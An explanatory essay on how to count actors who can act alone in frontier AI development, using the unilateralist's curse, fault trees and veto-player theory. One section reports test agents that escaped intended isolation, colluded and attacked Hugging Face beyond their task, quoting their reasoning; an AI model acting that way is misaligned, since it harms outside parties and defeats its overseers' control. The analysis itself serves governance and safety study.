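# Counting who can act alone in AI development: one consolidated project or many separate developers

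## Why the number of actors who can act alone matters

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are organisations that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Each decides for itself what to train and when to let others use it. Multipolar development means that several organisations make these decisions separately. The alternative is a consolidated project, a single national or international organisation that takes over all their frontier work.

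The usual argument for merging developers into one project is that they could then spend more on safety without falling behind competitors. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a current race among actors who want, or claim to want, to slow down but can't, because the others would overtake them. Even without a race, separate development would have a second problem. When any one of several developers can release something dangerous, the one that sees the least danger decides for everyone. New developers also keep appearing. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by The Economist of 29 new AI laboratories founded over two years. A new laboratory is not necessarily at the frontier, but any that gets there will make its own decisions.

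A consolidated project has decision-makers of its own. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a proposed project under direct US government control to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks. A board can approve or refuse new training runs, the project must pass formal checkpoints, and both technical staff and leaders can call an emergency pause. So the choice is between several laboratories that decide separately and one organisation with several internal approvals. To compare them, we need to count the unilateral actors in each, meaning the people, groups, organisations or AI systems that can bring about a given action without anyone else's consent.

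### What a developer can do with a model

Training a model produces its weights, the large set of numbers that determines how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. A developer releases a model by making it available to people outside the organisation, either by selling access while keeping the weights or by publishing the weights. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall the copies. Internal deployment means running the model inside the organisation, for instance to write code or do research, whether or not the model is ever released.

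A model can cause harm before it is released. Hastings-Woodhouse lists ways an internally deployed model could cause a catastrophe: an outsider steals the weights, the developers misuse the model, or the model copies itself out of the company's control.

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, treats releasing a model differently from using it internally. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new frontier model available to a third party, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The safety framework that developers publish each year must also assess catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But an analysis by the California State Assembly lists an amendment that removes risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosures and gives a state office confidential summaries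 instead. Outsiders can therefore see who releases models far more easily than who uses which models internally. In both cases, the law requires developers to report but lets them decide whether to release or use a model.

### The most optimistic estimate decides

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a harmful action to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning actors can take it alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) compares it to the winner's curse at auctions, where the bidder who most overrates an item wins it and so tends to overpay. One of the paper's historical cases is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people there could have introduced them. Thomas Austin, a livestock farmer, did so in 1859, expecting little harm, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

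In their model, an action has a true value V*, which is negative if the action does more harm than good. Each actor sees only V* plus a random error d, independent of the other actors' errors, and goes ahead if the total is above zero.

Suppose V* is −1, so the action is harmful. An actor wrongly judges it to be good, and takes it, only if d is greater than 1. If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, this happens 15.9% of the time. This probability is the error rate for one actor, p.

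A single actor holds back with probability 1 − p, here 84.1%. The harm stays away only if every actor holds back. Because the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply, and N actors all hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability P that at least one of them goes ahead is whatever remains:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For five actors, 0.841 to the fifth power is about 0.42, so P is 57.8%.

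| Actors able to act alone (N) | Probability that someone takes the harmful action (P) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 49.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% |
| 10 | 82.2% |
| 20 | 96.8% |

The probability first passes 50% with five agents. Bostrom and colleagues write that it does so with four, but the exact figure for four is just under 50%.

The actors' judgment is no worse in the lower rows of the table. The average of five actors' estimates will centre on the true value, −1, but the highest of the five will average about +0.16, and the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts. Bostrom and colleagues call this the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a group that pools reasonably good, independent judgments becomes more reliable as it grows.

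The same arrangement hardly ever prevents a good action. If V* were +1, nothing would happen only if all five actors were wrongly pessimistic, and the chance of that is about one in 10,000. Having many unilateral actors therefore does harm almost entirely by making bad actions more likely.

The model assumes that all the actors want what is best for everyone, but companies have other motives. A note in the earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas 2013), says that self-interested actors may go wrong because the action benefits them while harming others, or because they overrate what they themselves will gain. Either would push p above the value that honest error alone produces. The model also assumes that actors take their own estimates at face value. Actors who know about the curse can demand stronger evidence before they act, which would lower p.

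Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that it often matters in practice. He notes that many cities could afford to start a project to cool the planet, but that one is very unlikely to do so over the objections of the rest of the world. Treaties, regulators and long negotiations already do much to restrain optimists. He thinks the curse matters most where such protections are missing, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three. California's law has since made AI somewhat more regulated, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company a vote, so Armstrong's exception still applies for the purpose of this count.

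*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses "Unilateralist's Curse" in a different sense, to describe incentives in a race where the actors who most fear a catastrophe, and who trust their own safety work more than their rivals', have the strongest reason to win. In the 2016 model, the actors aren't competing, and the harm comes only from differences in their opinions.

### When one refusal is enough

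The same formula applies when a good action needs everyone's cooperation and any one actor can block it. Bostrom and colleagues give an example from Norse myth, in which the god Baldr could leave the underworld if every object in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused. Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

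Suppose V* is +1 and five actors each have a veto. Each has a 15.9% chance of wrongly judging the action to be harmful, so the probability that at least one blocks it is again 57.8%, compared with 15.9% for a single decision-maker. Vetoes therefore have their own version of the curse, and a project that adds them to prevent dangerous actions will also block some good ones.

With separate developers, the unilateralist's curse applies both to releasing models and to pausing development. Any one developer can release a dangerous model, and can also make a pause fail by refusing to join, if the pause works only when all of them take part.

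Designs for a consolidated project deliberately include vetoes. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from a research organisation, proposes nine founding countries and data centres with kill switches that the leaders of all nine can access. The switches are meant to prevent the United States from seizing the project. If any one government could use them to halt the work, and each had the model's error rate of 15.9%, which is an illustration and not an estimate of how governments behave, the chance that at least one of the nine would wrongly stop a worthwhile training run would be 78.9%. Such a mistake would usually only cause a delay, because a halted run can usually start again, whereas published weights cannot be recalled. The same design requires two-thirds majorities before the project may release weights, so no single government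 could formally order a release.

### What a merger does to the count

Merging five developers into one organisation does not settle how many actors can act alone. In the first scenario in the 2016 paper, a single group of scientists has accidentally made a strain of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them want to keep it secret, but one who disagrees mentions it at a conference.

Suppose five developers each have a chief executive who can order a release, and assume for now that nobody else can. If a merged project gives the decision to one director and truly leaves everyone else unable to act, N falls from five to one and P falls from 57.8% to 15.9%. Some risk remains because the director can still make mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues make this point about a rule that lets the tallest member of a group decide for everyone, which lifts the curse but leaves the group exposed to that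 member's mistakes.

Suppose instead that the five developers merge into one project with five divisions, and each division head keeps a copy of the weights and the means to publish it. N is still five, so P is unchanged. If the project also gives three officials or contractors the same access, N rises to eight and P to 74.9%.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds a similar pattern in the risk of theft. The risk depends partly on the number of projects, because each has its own security systems that can fail, and partly on the total number of people and buildings. A merged project that grew much larger than the developers it replaced could be more exposed than all of them combined.

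However, the comparison has to count individuals on both sides, because separate developers have insiders too. If two people in each of the five companies could release a model alone, the multipolar count is ten and P is 82.2%, well above the figure for the badly designed merger. Counting each company as one actor while counting individuals within the consolidated project makes merging look worse than it is.

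A count can also easily miss actors outside the listed organisations. Until the late 1970s, it was thought that only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep the secret. Then the staff of the Progressive, a magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it. A count of those governments would have missed the magazine. Counting a consolidated project as one actor likewise misses any developer beyond its reach. If it is a national project, other nations may have their own, and Bostrom and colleagues warn that leaving such decisions to national law only moves the curse up to the level of nations. With two national projects, each with a single decision-maker and the error rate used above, the chance that at least one acts mistakenly is 29.2%.

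### What the comparison needs

The number of actors is therefore a poor guide by itself. Comparing one project with many developers requires knowing who can take the action alone, how correlated their judgments are, what each could do, and how a merger would change all of this.

Correlation, written ρ, measures how closely the actors' errors of judgment vary together, from 0 when they are independent to 1 when they are identical. The formula above assumes that ρ is 0. If ρ is 1, the five actors always make the same mistake, so they amount to one actor and P is 15.9% instead of 57.8%. Real cases will tend to lie in between. The 2013 working paper acknowledges in a note that actual agents are likely to share some information and to be unsure how many other agents there are. A merger may well raise ρ, since people in one organisation see the same test results and answer to the same managers.

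An actor's stake is the harm it could cause by taking the action alone. The formula assumes that every wrong action is equally bad, but a merger can make that assumption false. The head of one developer among five controls that developer's models and computing power. The head of a consolidated project might control everything the five had, with fewer outsiders who have the expertise to notice that something has gone wrong. This is the main reason Forethought, in its 2024 note, judged centralisation "probably net bad", though with considerable uncertainty.

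## Decide which action is being counted and how it does harm

The number of people in an organisation who can act alone depends on the action. Suppose that in one laboratory only the chief executive can order the publication of a model's weights, twelve people can leak the weights by copying them onto a drive, and two hundred engineers can connect the model to a new tool. Anyone comparing this laboratory with a consolidated project has to pick one of these actions and count the people who can take it alone in each.

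The error rate p also differs between actions. An engineer who would never leak the weights might connect a model to the internet without thinking of it as a safety decision. If each of the twelve has a 0.1% chance of wrongly leaking the weights, and each of the two hundred has a 1% chance of wrongly connecting a dangerous tool, the formula for independent actors gives a 1.2% chance of at least one leak and an 86.6% chance that at least one person connects such a tool.

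The entries in this table describe typical arrangements. A company can change the last column by adding approvals of its own.

| Action | Is it reversible? | Is one actor enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | No | Yes, one company |
| Offering the model to the public but keeping the weights | Partly: the company can withdraw access, but cannot undo what users have already done | Yes, one company, though rarely one employee |
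| Using the model internally | Partly: the company can switch it off, unless the model has copied itself elsewhere | Yes, one company, and often one team |
| Starting a training run | Mostly: the company can stop the run and delete the weights | Yes, one company, though a large run needs too much hardware for one employee to start it unnoticed |
| Giving the model tools, such as internet access | Partly: the company can remove the tool, but cannot undo what the model did with it | Yes, often one engineer |
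| Leaking the weights | No | Yes, one insider with access |

Reversibility matters because it gives other people time to correct a mistake. Suppose five actors can each act alone, and each has the 15.9% error rate used earlier. If the action is publishing weights, the chance of harm is 57.8%. If the same five actors can each start a training run instead, and colleagues stop nine out of ten mistaken runs before they do any damage, the chance of harm falls to 7.7%.

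### Harm that happens only once

The unilateralist's curse applies to an action that has the same value no matter who takes it. Suppose five companies each hold a model that would help an amateur make the same dangerous virus. The harm comes when the first company publishes its model's weights, and a second publication adds little.

A simple check is to ask whether a second actor doing the same thing would make matters worse. It mostly wouldn't in the case of the virus, but a second company building a new system that might escape its control would add risk, because its system could fail even if the first company's turned out to be safe.

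### Each new system carries its own risk

Aaron Scher, commenting on the forum LessWrong, said that Forethought's 2024 note on merging Western developers had missed an argument. He compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are aligned systems, which do what their developers intended, and others are misaligned. Better safety research raises the share of aligned balls, but every project that builds an AGI draws another ball, and a single misaligned one could be catastrophic.

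Let r be the probability that one system causes a disaster, and K the number of systems. If their flaws are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − (1 − r)^K

With r at 5%, which Scher uses as an example, three systems give 14.3% and five give 22.6%.

This has the same form as the formula for the curse, but r is not an error rate. Scher also distinguishes the two, writing that the curse depends on actors holding different beliefs about an action's value. The urn argument does not require disagreement, since even if five developers all correctly put the risk at 5% each, the total risk would still be 22.6%.

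The two problems therefore need different remedies. Developers who pooled their estimates or took a vote would reduce the risk from the curse. But if they all concluded that a 5% chance of disaster was worth taking, they would still face the same risk from the urn, which only building fewer or safer systems would reduce.

Competition can make the urn problem worse. Developers who fear losing may cut corners, which raises r, and build more systems, which raises K. Scher points out that the argument holds even without a race, because more projects still mean more draws.

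His argument also depends on a bad draw doing more harm than a good draw can prevent. He expects that if one side wanted to destroy humanity and another with similar resources wanted to protect it, the destroyers would win. His reasons include that people die easily, that threats against their families could make them give way, and that engineered pandemics seem easier to start than to stop. He doubts that an aligned system would help much if it arrived only three months before a misaligned one. He calls these intuitions and grants that killing everyone with current technology would be pretty hard. But without this premise, more draws would also mean more chances of getting a system that protects everyone.

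### The weakest security decides

The number of projects also matters for theft, again regardless of the developers' opinions about release. A thief who wants a frontier model's weights needs to break into only one of the places that hold them.

Scher supposes that attackers would have a 50% chance of success against a single project. Against three projects, at 50% each, they would have an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once. He then lowers the chance to 33% each, because attackers would have to divide their effort and might care less about each target, but the chance of at least one success is still about 70%. Scher says these numbers are made up. If the chance against a single project is 50%, the chance against each of three projects would have to fall to 20.6% for the three together to be as safe as the single one.

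Differences in security between companies increase the risk of theft. Scher expects a government project to care about security at least as much as the average company does, while some companies will care less than average and be easier to steal from. If attempts to steal from three companies had success chances of 10%, 30% and 59%, the chance of at least one theft would be 74%, compared with 70% if each chance were the average, 33%. An attacker with the resources for only one attempt would choose the third company and succeed 59% of the time.

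The example treats a theft from any of the three companies as equally bad. Scher admits that this is a poor assumption, because some companies' models may be well behind the frontier and would do less damage if stolen. He keeps it because the main attraction of having several projects is that they balance one another's power, which requires their models to be roughly equal. It is therefore hard for a defender of separate projects to claim both that the companies balance one another and that stealing most of their models would do little damage.

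Forethought questions the 50% instead. A merged project might attract earlier and more serious attacks, because other governments would see from its existence how much the United States valued the technology. One of the note's authors added in the discussion that the government could probably protect two to five projects, not just one, to the second-highest or even the highest level on a common five-level security scale. If that is right, each company's risk might well fall below 20.6%. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the example shows only what each side needs to establish.

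### Whether one careful developer can protect the rest

The note has two authors, and both accepted that the urn argument was important, but not that more draws are necessarily bad. One replied that more projects also mean more attempts at making AI safe, and that a misaligned system would be less dangerous alongside powerful aligned systems than as the only powerful system. The other suggested that one good project might be enough to save the outcome, whereas Scher had assumed that one bad project would ruin it. A single responsible laboratory could find a reliable way to align AI systems and share it, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training makes models seek power, or work out safety practices that other companies could afford to copy. This author thought the world would have better odds with five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than with one project that had a two-in-five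 chance of solving it.

Economists use the terms "weakest-link" and "best-shot" for the two sides of this disagreement. A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to provide it, and economists had usually assumed that the amount available is the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), *From weakest-link to best-shot*, describes two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount equals the smallest contribution, written as X = min xᵢ in a correction to the paper (Hirshleifer 1985). For example, a sea wall that different landowners build in sections protects a town only up to the height of the lowest section, so each landowner has, in effect, a veto over the town's safety. Under the best-shot rule, the amount equals the largest contribution, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and everyone can use the best one.

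Which rule applies makes an enormous difference. Give each project a two-in-five chance of solving alignment, independently of the others:

| What safety requires | One project | Five projects |
|---|---|---|
| At least one project succeeds (best shot) | 40% | 92.2% |
| Every project succeeds (weakest link) | 40% | 1.0% |

Real cases can fall between the two. Cornes (2007) treats Hirshleifer's rules as the extremes of a range that also includes "weaker link" and "better shot" goods. For AI, the position on this range depends on how often a careful developer can stop another developer's dangerous system. In the earlier example, each system has a 5% risk. If a careful developer is always present, five developers are as safe as a single project that builds one system when the careful ones stop about 80% of the dangerous systems before they do harm. With three developers, the careful ones would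 have to stop about 66%.

Scher agreed that one good project might save the rest but thought it unlikely without some form of central control. If a laboratory proved that ordinary training produces power-seeking models, the government might stop the other companies, which he counts as centralisation. Or the companies might all be persuaded, which could gain one to three years before others caught up. Sharing a solution to alignment would mean giving valuable secrets to competitors, and he had seen little sharing of safety research that was useful in products. Assuming a laboratory had already done the work, he put the chances of meaningfully changing catastrophic risk at 75% for a shared alignment solution, 30% for the evidence about power-seeking and 20% for the safety practices.

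A careful developer's research is therefore a best-shot good until the developer finds an answer, because only one laboratory has to discover how to align a model. It then becomes closer to a weakest-link good, because every laboratory that builds a dangerous model has to use the discovery. Direct defence can stay closer to a best-shot good. If one company's AI finds a flaw in widely used software and the maker repairs it, everyone who installs the repair is safer.

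The problem with best-shot goods is that each developer may leave the work to another. *An experimental evaluation of weakest link/best shot models of public goods* (1989) tested how people behave under both rules and under the ordinary rule, which adds contributions together. When participants chose one after another, the results closely matched the theory. When they all chose at the same time, they made only partial progress towards the ideal. Developers who keep their safety work secret are more like the participants who chose at the same time, though a laboratory experiment can't tell us how large companies would behave.

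Part of the dispute is about what "centralisation" means. Scher would apply the word to very strict regulation, because one body then decides who may train which models. The note uses it only when a single project does all the pre-training, the large first stage of training a model. For counting unilateral actors, whose consent each action needs matters more than the number of organisations. For example, if five companies must each get a regulator's permission before a training run, none of them is a unilateral actor for that action unless it can start the run in secret.

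The two sides also ended closer together than they began. Scher became more optimistic about what experimental evidence could achieve. The author who had proposed the good apple thought its effect would be stronger for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. In a later exchange, the same author judged that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

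### Count the systems, not the organisations

The urn argument supports a merger only if the merged project builds fewer risky systems. Developers don't stop after one model, and a project that trains a new generation every year keeps drawing from the urn. With the risk at 5% per system:

| Arrangement | Systems built | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| One project, one system | 1 | 5.0% |
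| One project, four generations | 4 | 18.5% |
| Five developers, one system each | 5 | 22.6% |
| Five developers, four generations each | 20 | 64.2% |
| One project, twenty systems | 20 | 64.2% |

A project with the computing power of five companies could run several training programmes at once, which would put it in the last row. Scher wants a process that inspects each system carefully, uses the aligned ones for safety research, and builds no more until there is good reason to expect the next one to be safe. A merger might make such a process easier to impose, because fewer people would have to be persuaded. But a merger would not create the process, and a strict regulator could impose something similar on separate companies.

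The risk per system will also change over time. If safety research halved it with each generation, starting from 5%, four generations would carry a total risk of 9.1%. If growing capabilities doubled it each time instead, the total would be 59%. A merged project that built four systems with doubling risk would be far more dangerous than five companies that built one system each at 5%.

Deciding what counts as a new system also takes some care. A thousand copies of one model share any flaws it has, so they are not a thousand separate draws, although they could do more damage if they failed together. Retraining the model counts as a new draw if it could introduce a new flaw, and so does giving it a tool that could make an existing flaw dangerous.

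Systems from different companies are also not fully independent. If all five developers used the same training method, and any hidden flaw in it affected every system, their systems would all be safe or all be dangerous, and the chance of disaster would be 5% instead of 22.6%. But in that 5% of cases, no careful developer would have an aligned system to protect others, as the best-shot argument requires.

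## Find everyone who can take the action without others' consent

With the action chosen, the next job is to find every way it could happen and everyone who could make it happen alone. This takes four steps:

1. Name the action precisely, for example "someone publishes the weights of the newest model".
2. List every route to it, including bypasses, which are routes that avoid the formal approvals.
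3. Beside each route, write down whose consent it needs.
4. Mark every route that needs only one actor.

The actors on the marked routes are the unilateral actors for that action. In step 3, an actor's consent counts only if a refusal would close the route. If a lawyer signs off every release, but the chief executive could get another lawyer to sign that same afternoon, the first lawyer's consent doesn't count.

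### "Any one suffices" and "all are needed"

Safety engineers use a similar procedure, fault-tree analysis, to work out how a machine or a power station could fail. The nuclear industry began to assess its risks numerically after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). In 1981, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, which became the leading guide to the method.

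The engineer starts from the accident and works backwards through its possible causes. The causes join at two main kinds of branch, which IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* calls OR gates and AND gates. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough. For instance, the weights become public if the chief executive releases them or an engineer leaks them. At an AND gate, all the causes must occur together. An official release, for example, needs both the chief executive's order and the safety committee's approval.

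The engineer then looks for the smallest combinations of causes that produce the accident. When the causes are people, such a combination, called a minimal sufficient set, is a group of actors who can bring about the action together but could not if any one of them dropped out. Engineers call a set with only one member a single point of failure, and in an organisation that member is a unilateral actor.

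The sets also show who can prevent the action. An actor has a veto over the action as a whole only if that actor belongs to every minimal sufficient set. So if two actors can each act alone, nobody has such a veto.

### A small invented laboratory

Suppose the action is publishing the weights of a laboratory's newest model. The laboratory has a chief executive, a board of five directors who vote by majority, a safety committee, and four engineers with access to the weights. The engineers carry out any order that follows the laboratory's rules, and if one refused, another could upload them.

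| Route | Whose consent it needs | Is one actor enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary release | Chief executive and safety committee | No |
| Release after the board overrules the committee | Chief executive and board | No |
| Urgent release, which the rules allow without prior approval | Chief executive | Yes |
| Dismissing the chief executive and appointing someone willing to release | Board | Yes |
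| Leak | Any one of the four engineers | Yes |

Six actors can each publish the weights alone: the chief executive, the board and each of the four engineers. A release point is a place where one actor's approval is enough. The safety committee can close the ordinary route, but the chief executive can then use the urgent one. The committee is therefore not a veto point (a place where one actor's refusal stops the action), and it belongs to none of the minimal sufficient sets.

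If the laboratory abolished urgent releases, the chief executive would need either the committee or the board, and the count of unilateral actors would fall to five. The committee's approval would begin to matter, because the chief executive and the committee would form a minimal sufficient set. If the laboratory also required two engineers to unlock the weights together, no engineer could leak them alone, though any of six pairs could. The board would then be the only unilateral actor left, because it could appoint a willing chief executive and then overrule the committee.

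### Authority, power and access

The table assumes that everyone follows the rules except the engineer who leaks. Asking separately about legal authority, actual power and technical access helps to check this in a real organisation.

Legal authority is what laws, contracts and bylaws permit an actor to do. The test is whether these rules let the actor take or stop the action without anyone else's agreement, and reading the documents is usually enough to tell.

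Actual power depends on what other people would do. An actor can act alone if their order would be carried out even when others objected. They can prevent an action if the others would stop when they refused, though it also matters how long the others would stop for. Suppose the invented laboratory's engineers would obey a popular chief executive who ignored the safety committee. Abolishing urgent releases would then change the rules but not the number of people who can act alone.

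Technical access is the ability to take the action directly. An actor has it if they could act tonight with the accounts and equipment they already have. A junior engineer with no authority and little influence may still have it.

An actor who can complete the action through power or access belongs on the list. An actor with only legal authority goes on it provisionally until someone checks whether others would obey.

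People outside a laboratory's own staff can also have access to its models. Microsoft licenses OpenAI's models, and a few Microsoft teams had access to the code and weights, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Lokmat Times carried. Those teams would not appear on OpenAI's organisation chart. The access test would still be needed to determine whether any one person on them could have copied the weights out unnoticed.

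### Vetoes that add nothing

Political scientists have a well-developed theory of formal vetoes. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as an individual or group who must agree before the status quo can change. A president, a chamber of parliament or a party in a governing coalition can be a veto player. A group that decides by majority counts as one player, just as the invented laboratory's board counts as one actor. Tsebelis argues that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move further apart, and as the members of each one agree more closely.

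A committee that can only give advice is not a veto player. Tsebelis mentions scholars who think some upper houses of parliament likewise have no real power, only the authority that comes from considered opinions and distance from political conflict.

Under Tsebelis's absorption rule, even a formal veto makes no difference if the other veto players would already block everything its holder would block. Suppose a laboratory's chief executive would reject three of ten proposed releases, and its safety committee would reject two of those three. Requiring both to approve stops three releases, the same number as requiring only the chief executive's approval. If the committee also rejected a release that the chief executive favoured, requiring both approvals would stop four, so the committee's veto would make a difference.

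Scholars disagree about which institutions the rule covers. Most treat constitutional courts, which can strike down laws, as veto players. But *The German Constitutional Court as Veto Player*, by Hönnige, Engst and colleagues, explains that Tsebelis considers these courts veto players only formally, and always absorbed in practice.

The obvious evidence of a safety committee's independence is whether it has ever blocked something the chief executive wanted. A committee with no refusals on record might just follow the chief executive, or it might be so strict that nobody proposes a release it would reject. Proposals that staff withdrew or changed before the vote would suggest that the committee is strict.

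Some people who can act alone add no extra risk. For example, a deputy who would publish a model only when the chief executive would do so anyway belongs on the list but doesn't make publication more likely.

### The OpenAI board in November 2023

Veto player theories assume that whoever holds a veto will use it to further their own interests, as Ganghof (2003) explains in a review of the field. For a company, we must also check whether the formal authority would work if someone used it.

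On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any director without warning or a formal meeting. The board had six members, including Altman and his ally Greg Brockman, so the other four all had to agree, but together they could dismiss Altman without anyone else's consent.

The decision lasted five days. Of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, 745 signed a letter threatening mass resignations unless the board stepped down. One was Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Microsoft, a major investor, announced that Altman would lead a new research team there. By 22 November he was chief executive of OpenAI again, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

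The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode and concluded, according to OpenAI's summary, that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had not realised that dismissing him would "destabilize" the company, as Fortune reported in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). They had the legal authority to dismiss him but could not make the decision last. No employee could have reversed it alone either; it took hundreds of them acting together, with support from investors.

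The board won some concessions, as Altman and Brockman initially gave up their seats and Altman agreed to an investigation. But the dispute was about who should run the company, so we can't infer from it how employees would react if a board refused to release one model. They might care much less about that than about losing their chief executive.

Five days of control would have been enough time to publish a set of weights. To keep a model private, a board has to stay in control for as long as anyone wants to release it. A board that loses power too soon to maintain a veto can therefore still have time to make an irreversible release. In the invented laboratory, the board's ability to publish the weights depends on whether the engineers would obey its new chief executive for a few days.

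### GPT-4 in India

The joint safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft set up to review AI systems before release may never have had a chance to veto a test of GPT-4 on users. Microsoft ran the test in India in 2022, through its Bing search engine, without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. This account comes from a New Yorker investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, as summarised in the Indian newspaper Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

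An earlier Windows Central article, *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, reported that Microsoft had publicly tested the Bing chatbot in India in November 2022 and that users had already complained about it. This supports the account's claim that a public test took place, but not its claim that Microsoft bypassed the board.

If the New Yorker's account is right, the joint board had formal authority over the release, but Microsoft had the model, the servers and the users, so it could offer GPT-4 to the public on its own even though it had not developed the model. Anyone who counted only developers, or read only the agreement between the companies, would have missed Microsoft.

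A technical lock might have helped the joint board, for example if serving the model to outside users had required a key that the board held. It would not have helped OpenAI's directors, because employees and investors forced most of them out, and their successors would have inherited the key. So for each veto on paper, we need to check both whether someone can bypass it and whether someone can remove the people who hold it.

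### AI agents as actors

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. It has no legal authority, but it may have technical access. Like a person, it belongs on the list if it could take the action with the accounts and tools it already has, without any person agreeing. We can apply this test without deciding whether agents have beliefs or intentions, just as fault trees include faulty valves as well as careless operators.

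An incident in July 2026 shows why this question matters in practice. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which worked with the safety group Redwood Research.

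OpenAI paused some of its experiments over an earlier security problem, then approved the restart on 7 July. The tests therefore needed the company's consent, but the agents decided to attack without it.

Counting the agents as 700 unilateral actors would still be wrong. Together they reached some milestones that METR thinks none could have reached alone. Most of them were also copies of the same model. According to a summary by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026), the main model was an internal OpenAI model, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

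Because copies of a model share its flaws, asking 700 of them whether an attack is acceptable is more like asking one person 700 times than asking 700 people. If 700 independent actors each had a 0.1% chance of wrongly starting an attack, the chance that at least one would start it would be about 50%. If all 700 always judged alike, the chance would be 0.1%.

The agents also influenced one another. About 20% of those on the message board were taking part in the attack before one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, and the share then rose quickly to over 90%. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but went on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, adds that agents often pressed others to sacrifice their own tasks for the group. The shared model and the sudden rise after a single discovery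 are better evidence that the agents' judgments were linked than the 90% share alone, because independent agents would also join at that rate if each was very likely to join.

Copies do not always behave identically, however. METR found one agent that refused to take part. Another asked the group whether to email the owner of a dataset, and dropped the idea when one agent vetoed it. That veto worked only because the agent that asked chose to respect it. The refusal did not stop the attack, since hundreds of other agents could carry on. METR found no agent that alerted a person, but it searched the records largely with AI tools that it describes as often unreliable.

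When counting unilateral actors, it is sensible to list each model once for each set of instructions and permissions, and to note how many copies are running. Copies with different tools need separate entries because one may be able to do what another cannot. The number of copies still matters because small differences in what they see can lead one to act when the rest would not.

### Mistakes that change the count

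Job titles are a poor guide to the number of actors. In the invented laboratory, the single title "engineer" covers four people who can each act alone, while "safety committee member" covers none. A person who holds two titles is still one actor. The board's five directors count together as one actor because no director can act alone.

A list drawn from the organisation chart will leave out some people with access, such as contractors, a cloud provider's staff, or former employees whose accounts still work. If the laboratory rents its servers from a company where two technicians can each copy the weights, its count rises from six to eight. Some routes will remain unknown. According to IEEE, fault-tree analysts keep a cause they have not examined in the tree and label it an "undeveloped event". A list of routes can include possible security holes in the same way, to show that the count is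 a minimum.

A comparison with a consolidated project has to count individuals on both sides. Suppose five laboratories like the invented one merge under one chief executive and one board, and all twenty engineers keep their access. The merged project has 22 unilateral actors, eight fewer than the 30 in the separate laboratories. Requiring two engineers to unlock the weights together would reduce the project's count from 22 to two. The separate laboratories could adopt the same rule without merging, which would reduce their total from 30 to ten.

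## Turn approvals and vetoes into probabilities

The weights are more likely to be published by mistake if one engineer can publish them alone than if three officials must all approve. To calculate the difference, we need each person's error rate and the rule that combines their decisions. The formulas here assume that people's errors are independent. If people tend to make the same errors, requiring several approvals prevents fewer mistakes than the formulas imply.

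### Any one, all, or some of them

When any one of N people can act, the chance that someone wrongly does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N, as before. When an action needs the approval of k people, it goes wrong only if all of them make the mistake, so the probabilities multiply:

P = p^k

With p at 15.9%, a harmful action gets past two required approvals 2.5% of the time and past three 0.4% of the time.

Many boards need only a majority. Suppose a board of three needs two votes. A harmful action passes if exactly two members err, which can happen in three ways, each with probability p²(1 − p), or if all three err, with probability p³. The total is 6.8%. If m of n people must approve, the general formula is:

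P = the sum, from j = m to j = n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

Here j is the number of people who err, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. Setting m to 1 gives the formula for when each person can act alone, and setting m to n gives the formula for when all n people must approve.

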